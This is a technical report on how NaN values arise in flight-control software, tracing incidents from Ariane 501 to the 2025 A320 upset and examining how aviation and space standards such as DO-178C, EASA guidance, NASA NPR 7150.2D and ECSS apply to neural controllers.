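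A NaN logged during a bad flight may not have caused the problem. ArduPilot's limiter reports an internal error, "constraining nan", when it receives a NaN. In *Internal Error Code 0x1000400 Rover 4.1.5*, a user describes seeing this error after every compass calibration, with no lasting effect. Another user saw an internal error in flight, just before a quadcopter headed off in the wrong direction at 25 metres per second, despite a limit of 10. The pilot recovered it in Stabilize mode. The developers found that the attitude controller had received a NaN, but thought a bad compass calibration had probably caused the loss of control. The owner had also effectively disabled the fail-safe that should have made the drone land.

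*Flight termination* describes the crash of another vertical-take-off aircraft, running PX4 1.15.4, in which cause and symptom are similarly hard to separate. The telemetry first showed a warning about the accelerometer. The attitude estimate then became NaN and the fail-safe activated. The operators believe the aircraft crashed because the autopilot then triggered flight termination, a function that deliberately ends the flight. If they are right, the crash resulted from the software's response to a problem it had detected.

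### Ariane 501

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, is the best-known case of a destructive response to a numerical error, though it did not involve a NaN. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the rocket's two inertial reference units, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure its attitude and motion. The units had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other on standby.

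About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, each unit tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. The number was larger than 32,767, the maximum for such an integer, so the program, written in Ada, raised an exception. The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting a failure, saving a record of what had happened and shutting down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed within one 72-millisecond data cycle.

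The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had already stopped. The active unit's output included a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. It therefore swung the nozzles of both boosters and the main engine to their limits. The rocket turned until its angle of attack exceeded 20 degrees. Air loads then separated the boosters from the main stage, and this separation triggered the self-destruct system.

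The number that did not fit came from a routine for aligning the units before launch. The routine had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because the older Ariane 4 had needed it to in case of a late hold in the countdown. If the units had stored any integer in place of that number and kept running, the rocket would probably have survived.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". Stopping makes sense after a random hardware failure, because the standby unit is probably healthy, but a design error affects both units. Restarting was not an option either, because attitude is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown. The Board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists corrections that include a change to fault handling in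 the inertial units, with "no processor shutdown".

Engineers had looked for this kind of error beforehand. They identified seven variables whose conversion could fail and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the variable that failed, this reasoning didn't hold on Ariane 5, which builds up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in the flight. In formal verification terms, the safety argument didn't cover the input domain in which the software flew. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, and no test of the units used it.

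### Qantas 72

A faulty unit that keeps sending data can also be dangerous. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send incorrect values. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit sent intermittent spikes on all flight parameters, and two minutes later the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down.

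In the first event, the nose dropped by 8.5 degrees and the computers ignored the captain's sidestick for almost two seconds. In a second, milder event, the nose dropped by 3.5 degrees. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* reports that at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The unit had probably attached the label for angle of attack to altitude data. It marked the data as valid, and the values were ordinary finite numbers, so a NaN check would have passed them. The flight control computers compared all three units and had an algorithm for rejecting spikes, but it could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340 in which that limitation led to a pitch-down command. Airbus redesigned the algorithm.

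Investigators never found what triggered the spikes. The manufacturer's failure analysis during the unit's development did not identify this kind of failure, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*. A NaN that a conversion or a limiter has already turned into a legal number is just as hard to detect.

### The A320 upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. According to its preliminary account, reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025), Airbus identified the software design of the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) as a possible contributing factor. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered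 N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, states that the event lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred while control was switching from one ELAC to the other.

On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to replace the affected software version, L104, with the earlier L103+, and regulators made the change compulsory. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, according to *Single Event Upset* by SIDC, the Belgian solar data centre.

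Airbus first suggested that "intense solar radiation" might have corrupted the computer's data, as FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports. Visual Approach, an aviation newsletter, checked the radiation measurements for 30 October and found nothing unusual. A radiation storm arrived between 11 and 13 November, when the A320 fleet was still flying with the suspect software, but no aircraft reported a similar problem. Clive Dyer, a specialist in the effects of radiation on electronics, described solar activity on 30 October as ordinary, according to Asianet Newsable.

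That leaves cosmic rays, which arrive from outside the solar system regardless of solar activity. They produce showers of particles in the atmosphere, and one particle can flip a bit in a computer chip. SIDC considers a bit flip caused by a high-energy particle the most likely trigger. Wise (2026), in *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall*, reports that investigators reached this explanation by ruling out turbulence, the pilots and faulty sensors. It is plausible but hard to confirm, because a flipped bit leaves no physical damage and disappears when the computer overwrites it. Wise describes the corrupted value as an angle of attack in one place and as a climb in another, and nobody has published the value itself.

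The software matters more than the source of the particle. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) suspects that bit flips are quite common at cruising altitude and that most aircraft systems tolerate them. Daniels helped to write DO-178C and worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear software, which kept three copies of all critical data so that it could detect and repair a corrupted one. He guesses that L104 added a function that the other computer did not cross-check and that lacked this sort of protection. He can only guess because Airbus has released no details and the NTSB had not issued a final report by August 2026.

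No public evidence suggests that a NaN occurred on this flight, but a single flipped bit can create one. In binary32, every number from 1 up to 2 has the exponent E = 127, or 01111111 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits gives 11111111, or 255, which is reserved for infinity and NaN. An angle of attack of 1.5 degrees would become NaN, and one of exactly 1 degree would become infinity. The same flip in the number 3 would give a value extremely close to zero, which would pass any range check that allows zero.

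### NASA's study of 55 failures

In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (2024), Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, collected 55 significant software incidents from 1962 to 2023. The software produced wrong output in 85% of the incidents and went silent in 15%. The distinction affects the choice of protection, because a watchdog timer catches only silence, and rebooting was mostly ineffective against wrong output.

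These shares are only a rough guide. Prokop chose notable incidents, and some have nothing to do with aerospace, such as the 2021 Facebook outage and overdoses from radiation therapy machines. The classification also depends on whether one considers the whole system or a component. Prokop counts Ariane 501 as wrong output, which is right for the rocket as a whole, although its inertial units failed by shutting down.

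Prokop judged that extra code could have prevented 40% of the incidents, usually code to handle an unforeseen situation. The missing NaN check in the Roborace car was a fault of this kind. Prokop also found no incident caused by a programming language or development tools. The ModalAI bug did come from a compiler, but it caused no accident and would not have qualified for a list of major failures.

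### Crewed aircraft

Prokop lists no loss of a crewed aircraft caused by a NaN. The closest match is the Soyuz TMA-1 spacecraft, whose crew survived a steep ballistic re-entry in 2003 and landed 400 kilometres short. Prokop gives the cause as an "undefined yaw value", which may or may not have been a floating-point NaN.

This is some evidence that NaNs have not been a leading cause of accidents in conventional flight software, whose designers often take care to exclude them, but weaker evidence that they have never caused one. Prokop describes each incident in a line or two and sorts the errors into broad groups such as "code/logic" and "sensor input", either of which could include a NaN. Investigators could also miss a NaN if the software converted it to an integer before the flight recorder stored the command, because the recording would contain only a valid integer. The Roborace and drone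 cases were discovered because the logs contained the NaN itself.

The absence is even weaker evidence about neural controllers. None of the airliners or rockets described here used one, so their safety record doesn't cover networks whose hidden layers can turn a NaN into an ordinary command.

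## What aviation authorities require

DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, was finished in 2011 and was not written with neural networks in mind. A company seeking approval for a neural controller (the "applicant" in certification) still meets that standard first, because a network with frozen weights runs on the flight computer as ordinary software. It then meets newer policy on machine learning, much of which is still in draft as of late 2026.

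### Arithmetic, abnormal inputs and coverage in DO-178C

DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Development starts with written requirements. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, such as keeping an elevator command between −25 and 25 degrees. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them without further information. At levels A to C, developers must be able to trace the code back to low-level requirements, and those to high-level ones.

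At levels A, B and C, DO-178C requires a reviewer to confirm that the source code is accurate and consistent. It lists what to look at, including fixed-point overflow, floating-point arithmetic, exception handling and uninitialised variables, but gives no further detail. A reviewer who has never thought about NaN could tick off "floating-point arithmetic" after checking that the rounding errors are small.

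From level D upwards, the program must be robust, meaning that it keeps working correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. To test this, testers choose invalid values by dividing the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and trying one value from each. They also work out how incoming data can fail and, for filters and integrators, test the protection against arithmetic overflow. These tests would expose a NaN if a tester thought to try one. But for a pitch input that should lie between −90 and 90 degrees, a tester could easily stop at two invalid classes, too low and too high, which don't include NaN.

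Developers then measure how much of the code their tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. The required measure depends on the level, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025):

| Assurance level | Required coverage | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Each condition in a decision has changed the outcome on its own |
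| B | Decision coverage | Each decision has come out both true and false |
| C | Statement coverage | Each statement has run at least once |
| D | None | |

For the decision "a <= b && b <= c", MC/DC needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. The two-comparison elevator limiter also needs only three tests. Setting u to 30, −30 and 0 runs every statement and makes each comparison both true and false. The limiter passes all three tests with the coverage required for level A, but it still lets a NaN through.

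At Level A, the developer must also separately verify any machine code the compiler adds that does not trace to the source code. This might not catch a compiler that replaces a comparison with a minimum instruction, as happened on the ModalAI drone, because the instruction traces to a line of source code and behaves differently only for a NaN. A robustness test with a NaN on the flight computer would catch it.

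### When a proof may replace a test

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets an applicant substitute a proof for many reviews and tests. It sets three main conditions: the notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the applicant must justify that the analysis is sound, and the applicant must describe and justify every assumption. DO-333 gives assumptions about the target computer and the range of the data as examples.

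Both examples matter for NaN. An applicant whose proof treats the network as a function on the real numbers has to bound the difference from floating-point arithmetic. A proof for pitch readings between −90 and 90 degrees assumes that no other reading reaches the network. Usually a few lines of code have to make that true, and only one of these two versions does:

```c
if (pitch < -90.0f || pitch > 90.0f) reject = 1;       /* lets a NaN through */
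if (!(pitch >= -90.0f && pitch <= 90.0f)) reject = 1;  /* stops a NaN        */
```

Even the second version depends on compiling without options such as -ffast-math, which let the compiler assume that NaN never occurs. The compiler settings are therefore part of the assumption about the target computer.

Structural coverage is measured from test runs, which a proof does not produce. Instead, the applicant must show that the proof covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flow or extraneous parts. If the proof concerns the source code, the applicant must also show that the compiled code still has the proven property. Some testing on the target computer is still required, because a proof about a model of the hardware cannot show that the real hardware matches the model.

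The tools used to write proofs contain errors. An applicant who relies on a tool's output without checking it by other means must therefore qualify the tool. DO-178C assigns the tool a tool qualification level (TQL) from 1, the strictest, to 5, and a companion document, DO-330, sets the objectives for each level.

| Use of the tool | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
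| Checks the software, and the result also justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that converts a trained network into C code belongs in the top row, unless somebody verifies the C code afterwards. A program that proves the absence of NaN normally belongs in the bottom row, at TQL-5. For that level, the applicant must specify what the tool has to do and show that it does so in the environment where the engineers use it. If the applicant also uses the proof to justify leaving out the run-time NaN check, the middle row applies, which means TQL-4 at levels A and B. TQL-4 requires evidence of how the tool's makers specified, built and tested it, which few research prototypes have.

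### MISRA C Directive 4.15

The most explicit rule about NaN comes from MISRA C, a set of guidelines for writing safer C programs. The guidelines began as a project of British carmakers, and many industries now use them. Directive 4.15 in the 2023 edition requires that the evaluation of floating-point expressions not lead to "the undetected generation of infinities and NaNs". Programmers may therefore divide by a number that could be zero, provided that the program checks the result before it does any harm. MISRA classes the directive as required, so a project can depart from it only with a documented justification.

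MISRA C is a coding standard, not law. DO-178C requires applicants at levels A to C to adopt and follow a coding standard of their choice. A company that writes MISRA C into its plans must comply with Directive 4.15 on that project, but other standards may have no equivalent rule. As worded, the directive also covers only NaNs that arise from evaluating expressions, so it does not cover a NaN that can appear when a sensor driver copies four raw bytes into a floating-point variable.

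### Why these objectives do not fit a network

A network's specification is mostly its training data, and an algorithm sets its weights. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) checked a network with frozen weights against the objectives of DO-178C and found two basic conflicts.

A large neural network cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. An engineer can say why a weight is 0.8 in a controller with two hidden neurons, but nobody can link a single weight to a requirement in one with a hundred thousand weights. Dmitriev and colleagues also considered treating the weights as a configuration file. DO-178C has separate rules for such files, but they require the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues judged impossible for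 a large network.

The other conflict is over code coverage. A network's code is a few loops that multiply, add and apply the activation function, and its behaviour depends on the numbers those loops read. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. Stricter measures hardly help, because each ReLU makes only one comparison with zero, and in a layer of several hundred neurons almost any input makes some of these comparisons true and others false. One test can therefore satisfy MC/DC, the measure for level A, while showing the network's output at only one point. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describe the same problem in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

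Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a neural network can meet every DO-178C objective at level D without any new rules. They treat the trained network as the low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at this level, so a network can comply even though nobody can trace or review its weights. The high-level requirements stay in ordinary language, and ordinary tests can cover them.

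A network fits the existing standard most easily at level D, but that level also does not require the review of the source code's accuracy, which covers floating-point arithmetic. Nobody therefore has to examine the network's arithmetic for problems such as NaN. Robustness tests are still required, but only against the high-level requirements that the applicant chose to write.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) moved the same approach up to level C, where the objectives for low-level requirements do apply, for a system that reads airport signs from camera images. It reports that some of the required information is practically infeasible to identify directly because of the traceability problem, and that no suitable measure exists for the network's test coverage. To compensate, the design uses two dissimilar networks and compares their results. This works for errors that the networks make independently,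 but in a flight controller, two different networks that read the same faulty sensor could both hide the same NaN.

### EASA and learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has introduced a concept called learning assurance. Conventional development assurance covers errors in requirements, design and code. Learning assurance also covers errors in the data and the training. The applicant must show that the trained model generalises, meaning that it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data.

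EASA's W-shaped process adds a second V for learning to the V of ordinary development, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The applicant first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network must work, such as ranges of altitude, speed and sensor quality. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) derives such a domain for a collision-avoidance system, starting from a description of how the aircraft will operate. The applicant then collects data that represent the domain, trains the network and verifies it on independent data. Next, engineers convert the model for the flight computer and verify the result as they would other software.

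Bezzecchi and colleagues list the objectives behind these steps. One requires quantified bounds on generalisation. Another requires the applicant to document every change between the training environment and the flight computer and show that none degrades the model's behaviour. This second objective is the most useful against NaN. For example, a hidden value of 70,000 is harmless on a training computer that uses binary32 but overflows if engineers convert the network to binary16. EASA also expects an impact analysis whenever the processor or the development environment changes, which is sensible because processors differ in how they convert NaN to an integer.

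The data objectives could make a NaN fault harder to detect. Applicants have to show that their data are complete and accurate, and a common way to clean a data set is to delete records that contain NaN. Neither the training data nor the test data then contain an example of the fault.

EASA also classifies applications by how much they leave to the machine. Its paper for a conference of aviation regulators (EASA, 2026) describes four levels, numbered 0 to 3, which are separate from the lettered assurance levels. At Level 0, the system processes information in the background. At Level 1, it assists a person, who decides. At Level 2, it can decide and act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A neural controller that moves control surfaces while a pilot supervises seems to belong in Level 2, and one in an uncrewed aircraft without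 a remote pilot in Level 3.

None of this is a binding rule yet. EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper, on Levels 1 and 2, in March 2024 and stated that it was not definitive or detailed guidance. The agency can still apply it to individual projects through documents called Certification Review Items. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, and a second proposal will adapt the general framework to each branch of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its replies.

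Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August, may matter more for controllers. It adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Many researchers train neural controllers this way because there is no list of correct commands to copy. Issue 2 focused on supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers, so it left out much of the research on neural flight control.

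Proposed Issue 3 may also let applicants lower the assurance level by one step for an application that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic. This reading comes from mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on Issue 3's opening chapters. If the essay is right, the reduction would not help a network with full control of the elevator.

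### The FAA and the Collins cruise-level network

The FAA has started from individual products. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, it committed to using existing safety rules except where they prove inadequate, and to beginning with lower-risk applications. It acknowledged that conventional methods require a designer who can explain every aspect of the design, a requirement that is hard to meet with a trained network. The FAA also wants different methods for fixed networks (which it calls "learned" AI) and adaptive ones ("learning" AI), and it will approve fixed networks first.

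When existing rules do not settle how an applicant can show compliance, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method in a project-specific document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used an issue paper for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to a pilot. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. It belongs in level D because it only makes suggestions.

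Collins began with a white paper describing the network's design and purpose, required operating conditions, training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which sets out how this evidence satisfies the regulations. The issue paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for types of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network received no easing of the requirements for being only one component of a larger program. Cofer, one of the three, works at Collins, so their account comes partly from the applicant.

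Kyle Ford, another Collins engineer, described the project at a 2025 conference, according to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025). The work with the FAA took more than a year. Collins chose the function, which was not new, to test the certification path itself. Ford stressed that the network is frozen, so the same input always produces the same output.

The case is a limited precedent for flight control. A NaN in this network could leave the display blank or make it show an absurd altitude, and the pilot would ignore either one. If ReLU layers hid the NaN, the display might show a plausible but inefficient altitude, and flying at it would waste some fuel. With an elevator controller, the aircraft may respond to a wrong output before the pilot has time to judge it.

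### ED-324/ARP6983, the planned common standard

American and European regulators both accept DO-178C, and industry wants a similar shared document for machine learning. A joint committee of two standards bodies, the European EUROCAE and SAE International, has been working on one since 2019. It will be published as both ED-324 and ARP6983.

The draft covers what the committee calls a machine learning constituent, meaning one or more models together with the data processing they need. The constituent can therefore include code that scales sensor readings before they enter the network, along with any NaN check in that code. DO-178C continues to govern the software that implements the model. The applicant must also show that the model maintains its performance when it is moved to the flight system. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that nobody can verify this by examining the software or hardware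 alone, so the verification has to take place after integration.

In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for an August 2025 meeting with the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE describe the limits of the document's first issue. It covers only networks that learn from labelled data before deployment and do not adapt afterwards, and it goes no higher than assurance level C. According to the slides, the document treats supporting hardware, including graphics processors, as random hardware. This suits a chip that wears out, but not an accelerator that converts every NaN to infinity by design, as Apple's does, because that behaviour is the same on every unit. The applicant would have to find this behaviour under the separate hardware standard, DO-254, or during integration.

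Publication of the standard has been delayed. A first SAE ballot in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed for June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft in late 2026, with a target date of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, would require is due by the end of June 2027. Until a later issue includes reinforcement learning, controllers trained that way fall outside the standard, even at level D.

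### Level A and neural flight control

No published route leads to approval of a neural network at level A, the usual level for flight controls. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's statement that it will at first accept no machine learning in items at levels A or B. The committee behind ED-324 has not agreed on guidance for those levels. The FAA has no comparable ban, and it wrote in its roadmap that AI "can perform autopilot functions". An applicant could therefore in principle propose a level A network in an issue paper, but would have to replace the traceability and coverage objectives with something the FAA accepts. According to *DEM* (2024), a paper on certifying classifier networks, earlier work had discussed levels D and C, but none had reached level A.

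A more promising approach is to design the system so that the network doesn't have to meet level A. ARP4754B, the aviation standard for whole systems, lets a designer lower the level of one part if a catastrophe would require errors in two independent parts. One of them must then meet level A and the other at least level C, or both must meet level B. A run-time monitor and a conventional backup controller could meet level A while the network met level C, which is also the highest level ED-324 covers.

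It is unclear whether authorities would accept this combination for primary flight control. According to the committee's slides, applicants cannot use ED-324 if the hazard assessment leads to a level above C. The combination is allowed if that limit applies to the network as an item, but flight control is excluded if it applies to the whole function. Bezzecchi and colleagues also write that EASA does not lower the required level merely because a network is one part of a larger system, so the applicant would have to prove that the other parts are independent.

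A monitor that acts only when the command exceeds a limit will not respond to a NaN, so one fault would defeat both the network and the monitor. The two would then not be independent, and the argument for putting the network at level C would fail, however carefully the developers had built the rest of the monitor.

### Assuring the process or evaluating the model

EASA and the FAA agree on most of the difficulties but differ over which evidence matters most. Learning assurance and the draft ED-324 put much of their weight on how the applicant selects data, trains the model and documents each step. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to this emphasis and would rather evaluate the finished model. It has proposed six characteristics for which applicants would write requirements and supply evidence:

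- precision, or how closely the output matches the modelling data
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error in use
- the level of confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data over all valid inputs

The argument for evaluating the model is that a careful process can still produce a bad network, and passengers' safety depends on the network. Ford similarly argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a network. AIA, the trade association of American aerospace companies, also wants regulators to concentrate on end safety goals, although its main concern is that regulators accept one another's findings.

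The argument for assuring the process rests on the limits of testing. If a controller fails at a rate of p per flight hour, the chance of no failure in n hours of representative testing is about e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, an evaluator needs this chance to be at most 0.05, which takes at least 3/p hours without a failure. For a limit of 10^-3 per hour, which applies to minor failure conditions, that is 3,000 hours. For 10^-5 it is 300,000 hours, which could be done in a simulator. For 10^-9 it is three billion hours, and the result would depend on the simulator reproducing rare faults at their true rates. Statistical evaluation therefore works best for the less severe failure conditions, where the FAA is beginning.

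Either approach can miss a NaN. A bound on generalisation limits the average error over inputs like those in the data, and a NaN from a failed sensor is not like them. An evaluator who measures the finished model might count its failures with this line:

```c
if (fabsf(output - expected) > tolerance) failures++;
```

If output is NaN, the comparison is false and the program counts the test as a success.

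The FAA has the better case on NaN. What happens to a NaN depends on the compiler, the processor and the order of arguments in a limiter, none of which is affected by careful handling of training data. But the evaluation has to include NaN inputs and examine the code that will fly. A proof about that code can do more than statistics because it does not depend on how often each input occurs. EASA regards formal methods for networks as one of several emerging techniques that might become accepted evidence.

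### Which texts name NaN

Of the texts that an applicant is likely to use, MISRA C is the one that names NaN outright. The others cover it only by implication:

| Text | Status in late 2026 | What would cover a NaN |
|---|---|---|
| MISRA C Directive 4.15 | Coding standard, adopted by choice | Names NaNs and infinities |
| DO-178C | Accepted by the FAA and EASA | Floating-point arithmetic, arithmetic faults, invalid and corrupted inputs |
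| DO-333 | Supplement to DO-178C | Assumptions about the computer and the data range |
| DO-330 | Companion to DO-178C | The applicant's own requirements for the tool |
| EASA's learning assurance objectives | Guidance and proposed rules | Robustness and faithful conversion to the flight computer |
| The FAA's six characteristics | Under discussion with industry | Behaviour outside the operational design domain |
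| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Preservation of the model's performance in the flight system |

An applicant can close the gap by writing NaN into the high-level requirements. Robustness tests against those requirements apply even at level D, so testers would then have to try a NaN whether or not any standard mentions it. A limiter made of fmin and fmax satisfies the requirement "For every input, including NaN and infinity, the elevator command shall be a finite number between −25 and 25 degrees" by driving the elevator to −25 degrees when it receives a NaN. The applicant therefore also has to require the program to treat a NaN from a sensor as a failed sensor, report any NaN that arises in its own calculations, and switch to a safe command within a stated number of cycles.

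## What space agencies and launch regulators require

No authority certifies spacecraft the way the FAA or EASA certifies airliners. Whoever pays for a spacecraft sets most of its software requirements, usually through a contract. Regulators license launches and re-entries, mainly to protect the public. A space agency that buys a satellite can insist on strict software rules, while a university that flies its own small satellite can largely write its own.

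### NASA's software rules

NASA (2022) sets out its software rules in NPR 7150.2D, a directive in force until March 2027. It binds NASA's own centres, and contractors only as far as their contracts require. A project can get relief from a requirement if it records the risk and its reasons and the responsible official approves, whereas an airline cannot excuse Airbus from DO-178C.

The directive sorts software into six classes, of which the first three matter for flight control. Class A covers crewed spacecraft, Class B covers uncrewed ones, and Class C includes CubeSats, small satellites built from standard 10-centimetre units. The classes depend on the software's purpose and NASA's investment in it, as well as the harm it could do, so they do not match aviation's assurance levels.

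Separately, a project has to decide whether its software is safety-critical. If it is safety-critical or mission-critical, NPR 7150.2D requires a list of protections in the code. None of them mentions NaN, but several would cover it:

| Required protection | What it would mean for a NaN |
|---|---|
| Integrity checks on inputs and outputs | Test sensor readings and commands for NaN |
| Error handling | Act on a NaN instead of passing it on |
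| Response to an off-nominal condition in time to prevent a hazardous event | Set a maximum number of cycles before the response |
| Detection of accidental memory changes | Catch a flipped bit that turns a stored weight into NaN |
| No single software event may start an identified hazard | One NaN must not be able to cause a hard-over |
| Ability to put the system into a safe state | Have somewhere safe to go once the check has found the NaN |

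The directive does not define an integrity check, so a developer could still meet the requirement in the first row with a range check that lets NaN through. Safety-critical code also needs full MC/DC coverage, but tests can reach full coverage of the two-comparison limiter without including a NaN input.

Some of the general requirements are more useful. Projects must run static analysis tools, which look for defects without running the program. They must also validate the software on the target platform or in a high-fidelity simulation, which NASA says typically has the same processor as the real system. Such validation would expose differences in how processors convert NaN to an integer if the tests include a NaN.

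NASA's NPR 7150.2D has no requirements specific to machine learning, so a neural controller has to meet the same requirements as other software. In Classes A to C, developers must trace requirements to design components and design components to code, which is impractical for a network's weights, as it is in aviation. Other rules fit a network better. Code that a tool generates, such as C code converted from a trained network, has to pass the same checks as handwritten code, and the supplier must give NASA the models and data that went into the tool. If a project uses a simulator to qualify flight software, it must first validate the simulator. This matters for controllers trained by trial and error because developers often test them in the same simulator they used for training. Projects also need acceptance tests for data uploaded in flight that changes how the software behaves, such as a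 file of new weights.

NASA projects must verify by test every software requirement that traces to a hazard, such as "the torque command shall always be finite". Under DO-333, an aviation applicant can replace many tests with a proof, but a NASA project would need approved relief to do so for these requirements.

NASA labels the companion document, its *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (NASA-STD-8739.8B, 2022), mandatory. Under this standard, software is safety-critical if it can contribute to a hazard or if it controls or detects one, so a run-time monitor is safety-critical along with the controller it checks. The standard assigns tasks to assurance staff, who check the developers' work against NPR 7150.2D. It also lists possible software causes of hazards, including division by zero and missing checks on input data. An analyst who works through that list is more likely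 to think of NaN than one who reads only NPR 7150.2D. A NASA handbook, NASA-HDBK-2203, explains both documents but is only guidance.

### European standards

European space projects use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a partnership of ESA, national space agencies and industry. An ECSS standard becomes binding when a customer writes it into a contract, and the customer can drop or change requirements. ECSS-E-ST-40C covers software engineering, and ECSS-Q-ST-80C covers software product assurance, which checks both the product and how the supplier develops it. ECSS published revisions of both in 2025.

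The standards use four criticality categories, based on the worst consequence of a software failure:

| Category | Worst consequence | Required test coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of life | MC/DC |
| B | Critical, such as loss of the mission | Every decision both true and false |
| C | Major degradation of the mission | As agreed with the customer |
| D | Minor or negligible | As agreed with the customer |

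In categories A and B, an organisation independent of the supplier must also verify and validate the software.

ECSS-E-ST-40C is more explicit than DO-178C about numerical errors. It requires the supplier to verify that the source code is robust, gives division by zero and run-time errors as examples, and recommends static analysis for errors that are hard to detect at run time. It does not specifically mention NaN. A supplier could argue that 0/0 is not a run-time error under IEEE arithmetic, since the program continues with a defined result. It would be wise for an assessor who wants NaN covered to settle this in the contract.

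ECSS rules also allow a trade similar to the one in ARP4754B. Software for a function whose failure would be catastrophic can drop from category A to B if something else prevents the catastrophe, such as a hardware device, an operating procedure or other software. That other software must be in category A. A neural controller with a category A monitor could therefore be in category B, but, as in aviation, the monitor would have to respond to a NaN.

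A separate ECSS handbook on machine learning, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A (2024), gives guidance on learned components. Like all ECSS handbooks, it is not binding. Among other measures, it proposes a "safety cage", a set of rules that intervene when a learned component is about to take the system into a dangerous state. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) gives similar advice and also recommends run-time monitoring and a deterministic fallback. These guidelines come from a research project and are not binding either.

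### Licensed launches in the United States

Commercial launches and re-entries in the United States need an FAA licence under Part 450 of the federal aviation and space regulations, but launches the government carries out for itself do not. The licence protects the public on the ground, at sea and in the air. For each launch, the expected number of public casualties must not exceed 1 in 10,000, and the risk to any one person must not exceed 1 in a million.

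These limits are a poor measure of whether the rocket will reach orbit. Suppose that a NaN destroys one rocket in 50, and that each such failure causes an average of 0.0005 casualties because the debris nearly always falls into a closed area of sea. The NaN then adds 0.00001 expected casualties per launch, a tenth of the limit. The rocket could therefore meet the limit even though a customer would reject it. The loss of Ariane 501 was likewise a failure that destroyed the rocket but hurt nobody.

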